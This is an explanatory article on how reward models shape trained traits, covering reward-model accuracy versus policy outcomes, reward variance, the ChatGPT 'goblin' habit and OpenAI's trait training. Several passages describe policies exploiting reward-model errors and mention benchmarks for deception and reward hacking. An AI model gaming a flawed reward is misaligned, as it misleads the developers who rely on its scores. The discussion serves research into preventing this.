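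Selecting on a reward can have welcome side effects. As Rosu and Wang's auditor improved at finding hidden behaviour, the realism of its investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0 on their scale, although they hadn't optimised realism separately. The judge may have preferred realistic investigations, which would make realism closer to an unstated part of the target than a side effect.

Soubki and colleagues say the equation doesn't forecast reinforcement learning. To calculate ω, a developer needs the policy after the training step, and by then could measure the trait directly. The equation can forecast best-of-n selection, because the scores determine the weights in advance. A developer can have a judge rate the trait in one batch of ordinary responses, apply the weights for various values of n, and estimate how each would change the trait before choosing one. The estimate becomes unreliable once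 n is large enough that a few responses carry nearly all the weight.

For reinforcement learning, Soubki and colleagues recommend measuring unwanted traits throughout training instead of only at the end. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar practice of tracking flags for misaligned behaviour across training steps and using them when deciding whether to continue a run. Soubki and colleagues also suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait from the reward. That could work, but a penalty can push the policy towards other features. Lamparth and colleagues found that a penalty on length raised stated confidence.

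### Which pressure moved the trait

The covariance between the reward and a trait gives the size of the change in the trait but not its cause. In simple cases, a developer can split the covariance into the parts contributed by each component of the reward. Suppose the reward is the sum of a humility score and a general helpfulness score, and the humility score has a covariance of +0.25 with the trait. General-purpose reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, so the helpfulness score might have a covariance of −0.30. Covariances add, so the total is −0.05, and with β at 1 the trait falls by 0.05 units. The policy would become less humble even though the developer was rewarding humility, and the humility model's pairwise accuracy would not help explain why.

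Real training applies many pressures at once. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for describing these pressures quantitatively. It is meant to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause rather than the result. The researchers report that they have checked the framework empirically across reinforcement learning pipelines and models. They argue that explanations of why traits become more common during training are still mostly qualitative, and that measurements would let people test these explanations against each other.

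### The goblins in ChatGPT

A trait reward had an odd side effect in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was especially common in conversations with users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles ChatGPT offered.

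The instructions for that personality were to be a playful and wise mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other responses.

OpenAI had trained its models with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. To see whether that reward was responsible for the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in their outputs, it compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained either word with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

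That percentage is the share of datasets in which the difference was positive, however small. It doesn't show how often a goblin output beat its rival, as a pairwise accuracy would, or by how much. The post reports no pairwise accuracy for the Nerdy reward. The comparison also doesn't show whether the word itself raised the score, since outputs with goblins in them may have been more playful in other ways. Rewriting the same output with and without the creature, as Reber and colleagues do for other features, would help separate the effect of the word from the effect of a more playful style.

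High pairwise accuracy for playfulness would not have protected against a preference for the word "goblin", because a preference for such a rare word barely changes the accuracy. Yet a small advantage compounds over training. If one response in 1,000 mentions a goblin and each step multiplies the odds of a mention by 1.01, about one response in eight mentions a goblin after 500 steps. At the first step, the covariance in the Price equation is 0.00001, which is too small for any developer to notice.

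The habit also spread to responses that never received the reward. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but as goblin mentions increased there, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. The reward couldn't directly favour goblins in responses it didn't score, but the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes goblins more likely in one setting can make them more likely in others. This is why the Price equation uses the change in a response's probability rather than its reward. OpenAI hoped for a similar spread when it rewarded epistemic humility and other beneficial traits in a limited set of situations.

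Best-of-n selection with the Nerdy reward would have carried less risk. It doesn't change the policy's parameters, so the goblins would have stopped when the selection stopped, unless someone trained a model on the selected responses. OpenAI believes that something like this also happened. Some outputs that the reward had favoured contained goblins, and later training reused model outputs as examples to imitate, which strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

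OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which launched without a Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins to Codex, its coding tool.

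## Whether a more accurate reward model gives a better policy

The formulas for best-of-n selection predict that a more accurate reward model produces responses with more of the trait, if the developer measures accuracy on the policy's own responses and scores and traits follow bell curves. Researchers have tested this by optimising policies with several reward models of known accuracy. Most of this work concerns the general quality of answers, so it is only indirect evidence about humility or warmth.

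### Three experiments from 2024

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models from one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by swapping the winner and loser in a different share of the training pairs for each. They let each model in turn play the part of the true reward and treated the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gives 90 combinations. For each one they measured the copy's pairwise accuracy on RewardBench and the share of the possible gain that the copy delivered:

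share of gain = (true score after optimising the copy − starting score) / (true score after optimising the true reward − starting score).

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for selecting the best of 1,280 responses and 0.61 for training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a drift penalty. The paper's abstract calls the relation weak, which understates correlations of that size.

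Still, a developer who picked the most accurate copy would often have missed the best policy. For each true reward, Wen and colleagues ranked the nine policies and calculated 1/rank for the one that came from the most accurate copy. The average was 0.63 for selection and 0.52 for PPO. Always picking the best policy would give 1, always picking the second best 0.5, and picking at random 0.31.

The ten models differed only in their amount of random label noise. In practice, reward models also differ in which surface features they reward, so this comparison probably makes accuracy look more useful than it is. In a further test, the correlation was much lower among reward models trained on different amounts of data than among reward models of different sizes, perhaps because the models trained on different amounts of data had such similar accuracies.

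Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy. They trained three T5 models, from an early family of small language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They used reward models taken from many points in training, so that accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then scored the finished policies with separate reward models.

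Those judges had accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, about the same as the best of the reward models tested. A judge that errs on three cases in ten can easily rank two similar policies in the wrong order. However, errors shared by the judges and the most accurate reward models can't explain the paradox, because they should have made the policies trained on those models look better than they were.

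Chance might explain part of it. If accuracy made no difference and the researchers compared 20 reward models, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only one time in 20. So when a less accurate model produces the best policy, that is better evidence that other things matter besides accuracy than that high accuracy does harm. Chen and colleagues also define accuracy as correct yes-or-no classification, so their figures aren't directly comparable with pairwise accuracy. One factuality model reached 64% after only two training steps, which suggests that guessing the more common label does fairly well on that task.

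The third experiment had human judges. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used each of nine popular reward models to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The policy wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The response the reward model scored highest became the winner, and a response of random rank became the loser. After DPO training on these pairs, the researchers put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

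After 12,190 votes, the policies' Elo ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216. A gap of 44 points means people would prefer the best policy to the worst about 56% of the time. Llama without the extra training was rated 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no improvement that voters could detect. One of the four was the Skywork model with the best RM-Bench average in 2024.

### Which accuracy figure predicts the policy

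Frick and colleagues designed an inexpensive test, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to predict those ratings. Of the dozen metrics they compared, pairwise accuracy on 16,038 earlier human votes from Chatbot Arena predicted the final ratings best, with a correlation of about 0.77.

The study also used each reward model to rank 20 well-known language models and compared the ranking with the human one. Agreement between the two rankings had almost no correlation with the policies' final ratings. A reward model can misjudge many individual pairs and still rank language models correctly, because the errors average out over thousands of comparisons. DPO learns from the individual pairs, so those errors affect the policy.

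Accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones predicted the ratings less well than accuracy on human votes did. Scores on RewardBench were negatively correlated with the ratings, but the negative sign may not mean much. The researchers had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, so their scores varied little. Newer reward models do far better on conflict pairs than those of 2024, and the relation between accuracy and the ratings may differ for them.

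The best predictor was a reward model's accuracy in its worst category of prompts, with a correlation of about 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that this is because a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one category. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only nine policies. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 on nine points runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers picked out the best metric after trying many. It also matters that the test votes and the final votes came from the same website. For a trait, this would be like taking the test labels from the same judges who will later rate the policy.

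Wen and colleagues found that testing a reward model on the policy's own responses didn't consistently make accuracy a better predictor of how good the policy would be. For best-of-n selection, the correlation was 0.64 with the policy's own responses and 0.70 with those of an older model, Vicuna. The quality of the responses mattered more. For best-of-n, the most informative pairs contained a middling response and a poor one. For PPO, they contained a very good response and a middling one, probably because PPO had moved the policy further, to responses that the true reward scored highly.

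Razin and colleagues reached a different conclusion about whose responses to use. In their experiments, reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but inaccurate on the policy's own gave poor results. The difference may come from how each group made its reward models. Wen and colleagues varied the noise in otherwise identical data, so a model that was better on one set of responses was probably better on all of them. Razin and colleagues varied the source of the training responses, so a model could be good on one source and bad on another. A developer comparing reward models from different teams is closer to Razin and colleagues' situation, and should test on the policy's own responses.

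Two simple changes to the accuracy test seem to make it a little better at predicting the policy's outcome. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation between accuracy and outcome under PPO from 0.64 to 0.67. Testing on the same kind of prompt the policy would face helped more. For best-of-n on maths prompts, accuracy on maths pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of pair. Calibration error barely predicted the outcome.

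### How a perfect ranking can give slow progress

The 2024 experiments showed that accuracy is an incomplete guide to how good the policy will be, but they didn't explain why. In 2025, Razin and colleagues gave an explanation that doesn't assume accuracy itself is harmful. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure.

Consider a policy with one adjustable number for each possible response. A small training step changes that number in proportion to

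probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score).

Suppose the policy hedges in 20% of its answers to questions beyond its knowledge. One reward model scores hedged answers 1 and direct answers 0. The average score is 0.2, so a hedged answer scores 0.8 above average, and the push towards hedging is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A second reward model scores hedged answers 0.01 and direct answers 0, which reduces the push to 0.0016. Both models rank every pair correctly, but at the start of training the policy learns a hundred times more slowly from the second.

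Razin and colleagues summarise the spread of scores as reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared score gap between two randomly drawn responses. They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance falls to a thousandth of its original value, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. The hard part of the proof is showing that training can't start slowly and then speed up. When the variance is low, the rate at which the gradient changes is also small, so the gradient stays small for a long time.

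Multiplying all the scores by 100 may not solve the problem. Developers already put reward models on a common scale, and the scores can still vary too little over a policy's responses. For example, a reward model might give −10 to insults, 0 to direct answers and 0.01 to hedged ones. Its scores would vary a lot over a test set that includes insults, but hardly at all over the responses of a policy that never insults anyone. Enlarging the small gaps also enlarges the random error in the gradient, which developers have to estimate from a few samples. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change the pattern.

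"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy arbitrarily slowly, while one that gets nearly every pair wrong can improve it quickly. The inaccurate model in the proof scores one very good response far above everything else and ranks the rest badly, so training quickly moves the policy to that response. The result assumes a policy with a separate number for each response, which real language models don't have, and exact gradients, which developers can't compute.

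To see whether the effect occurs in real language models, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as a stand-in for the true reward and trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of training prompts whose pairs came from the policy. They also compressed ArmoRM's scores to make a reward that ranks responses identically but varies little. The table shows three of the five models and the two perfectly accurate rewards, ArmoRM and its compressed version.

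| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true score much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect models raised the true score more than training on ArmoRM directly. Across the five trained models and the compressed reward, the gain in true score after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

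One of those six rewards combines perfect accuracy with very low variance, so the negative correlation is not a general rule. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so comparing only these models can't separate the two effects. The compressed reward differs from ArmoRM only in how its scores are spaced, so comparing those two isolates the effect of variance.

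The advantage of the less accurate reward models was also temporary. With longer training, the true scores of policies trained with them levelled off sooner and could fall. Policies trained with accurate reward models reached a given true score with less drift from the original policy.

### Accuracy, spread and drift

The bell-curve model from the previous section helps to reconcile these results. At the ideal end point of reinforcement learning, the gain in the trait is the covariance of score and trait divided by β, the strength of the drift penalty. Writing the covariance out gives

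gain in trait = ρ × (standard deviation of score) × (standard deviation of trait) / β.

Pairwise accuracy determines ρ but not the standard deviation of the scores. When β is 1, a reward model with 65% accuracy and a score standard deviation of 1 raises the trait by 0.45 standard deviations, while one with 85% accuracy and a score standard deviation of 0.3 raises it by only 0.27. If the developer trained a policy on each with the same settings and chose the reward model that raised the trait more, they would choose the less accurate one.

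But the policies have not drifted equally far. In this model, the drift, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the variance of the score divided by 2β². It is 0.5 for the first policy and 0.045 for the second. Lowering β to 0.3 for the more accurate reward model makes the drift equal, and the gain becomes 0.89, twice that of its rival. In general,

gain in trait = ρ × (standard deviation of trait) × √(2 × drift).

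A reward model's accuracy determines how much of the trait a policy gains for a given amount of drift, while the spread of its scores and β together determine how far the policy drifts. According to Razin and colleagues' theory, if the spread is small, real training may take too long for the policy to drift that far. A comparison of reward models should therefore report the trait both at equal drift and after equal training time.

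Best-of-n selection doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy generally predicted the outcome better for best-of-n than for PPO.

### The best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance is measured over a policy's responses, so the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. Suppose one humility model separates boasting from plain answers but gives all plain answers about the same score, while another separates plain answers from ones that admit doubt. The first may work better for a policy that often boasts, but it gives almost no signal to a policy that never does. Razin and colleagues prove a general version, in which training with each of two reward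 models is fast for one group of policies and arbitrarily slow for another, even though all the policies start with the same average true reward.

They also trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that gave the highest true score varied with the policy. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. But its high variance did not make up for its inaccuracy, so the true score did not rise to match.

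For trait rewards, the risk of low reward variance is greatest when the training data consist of contrastive pairs. A reward model can learn a wide gap between a humble answer and an arrogant one while giving nearly equal scores to the policy's ordinary answers. In the Pythia experiment, the reward variance doubled when all the training pairs came from the policy instead of none. A developer can check for the problem with little effort by sampling about ten responses to each of a few hundred prompts and comparing the variance within prompts across candidate reward models on a common scale.

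### Why a low error guarantees little

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model with a low enough average error guarantees low regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one under the true reward. It also proves that, for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can have that error and still lead to a policy with high regret.

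A reward model's error is an average over the data, but optimisation changes which responses the policy writes. Suppose true scores run from 0 to 1, and 1 in 10,000 responses in the data is of a kind that the reward model scores 1 when the true score is 0. The model scores all other responses correctly, at close to 0.4. Its average error is 0.0001, and its accuracy on random pairs is about 99.98%. A policy that maximises the model's score will still write only the kind of response that the model scores wrongly.

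A drift penalty helps if it is strong enough. At the ideal end point, the faulty kind makes up about 4% of the policy's responses with β at 0.1 and 94% with β at 0.05. Fluri and colleagues show that such penalties don't remove the problem in general. A penalty strong enough to be safe also limits how much of the trait the policy can gain.

Theorems like these prove what can happen but don't measure how often it does. Wen and colleagues found both outcomes at similar accuracy. When they used one reward model as the true reward, the true score hardly declined as they selected from more responses, but when they used another, it fell clearly for nearly all the copies.

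### Personal preferences and "policy accuracy"

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies narrow preferences that are closer to traits, such as an individual's writing style. Training a separate policy for every user would cost too much, so the paper uses reward-guided decoding. At each step, the policy proposes the most likely next words, the reward model scores the text so far with each one added, and the system picks the word with the best combination of likelihood and reward.

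A reward model trained on finished responses may be poor at scoring unfinished ones. Rezk and colleagues therefore define policy accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which the decoding score, which combines the reward with the policy's likelihood, ranks the preferred response higher. On a dataset of preferences between summaries, one method had 76.8% reward-model accuracy but 55.1% policy accuracy with the largest policy. The policy's likelihoods alone ranked 64.6% of the pairs correctly. Another method had 82.6% reward-model accuracy and 81.0% policy accuracy. Across all the methods and three policy sizes, the Kendall correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.08 to 0.31.

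Policy accuracy still measures how the policy ranks existing texts. To test what the policy writes, the researchers built a benchmark in which the policy is given a scientific paper's abstract and has to write the title that the paper's author would choose. In each preference pair, the winner was the real title and the loser was another researcher's title for a similar paper. The researchers had first used titles written by a language model as losers, but a simple classifier could spot those by their style.

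The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter policy. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with the real title, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 |
| Average of per-user models | 67.3% | 64.0% | 45.9 |
| Reward model averaging over all words | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| No reward | – | – | 45.5 |
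| Examples of the user's titles in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

Two reward models almost 18 points apart in accuracy produced titles that scored practically the same on this measure. The researchers conclude that accuracy fails as a way of choosing reward models. However, both models improved on no reward by only half a point, so there was hardly any improvement for accuracy to explain. Policy accuracy was also a poor guide to the quality of the titles, since the model that averages over all words had the highest policy accuracy of the three but did worse than no reward.

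The experiment gives strong reason for caution about reward-guided decoding, but it is weaker evidence about best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores complete responses. It also shows that a reward model's scores can be very misleading when used to evaluate the outputs it guided. The standard reward model scored the titles it guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time. Showing the policy some of the user's earlier titles worked better than using any of the reward models, so a developer training for a trait should include a comparison with this simpler method.

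### OpenAI's training on beneficial traits

The OpenAI experiment of June 2026 measured a trait reward by its effects on the policy. Jagadeesh and colleagues chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, expressing uncertainty and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations to test them in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard data. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on standard data.

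The reward came from written criteria for each conversation rather than from a reward model trained on preference pairs. In one example, a user asks whether a medical study that the assistant cited earlier is real. Under the criteria, the response should clearly retract the claim, avoid invented citations and summarise the evidence with suitable caution. Unlike a general preference for hedging, written criteria can describe what uncertainty is warranted in a particular case.

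The trained model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 benchmarks that other researchers or other OpenAI teams had built independently, covering topics such as deception, reward hacking and health advice. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

Some of the benchmarks resemble the training conversations, so the researchers also trained a model with trait data from health alone. It improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of reward hacking in code. A second model, whose trait data excluded health and science, still improved on health evaluations. Learning the style of good medical answers would not easily explain both results.

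The evidence that the changes last is less clear. The trained model held up better than the baseline when prompted to give bad medical advice. It also held up better when the researchers deliberately trained it on such advice, but in that test they compared it with a model that had no reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that the difference could therefore come from reinforcement learning in general.

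In their post, Jagadeesh and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the reward signal. One could measure it by having people compare pairs of responses for a trait and counting how often the response they prefer also scores higher under the criteria. The benchmark results are better evidence that the training worked than such a figure would be, because they measure what the trained policy does. But OpenAI compared training with and without the trait criteria, not training with more and less accurate signals. To find out how much accuracy matters here, someone would have to repeat the training with deliberately less accurate grading and run the same 53 benchmarks.
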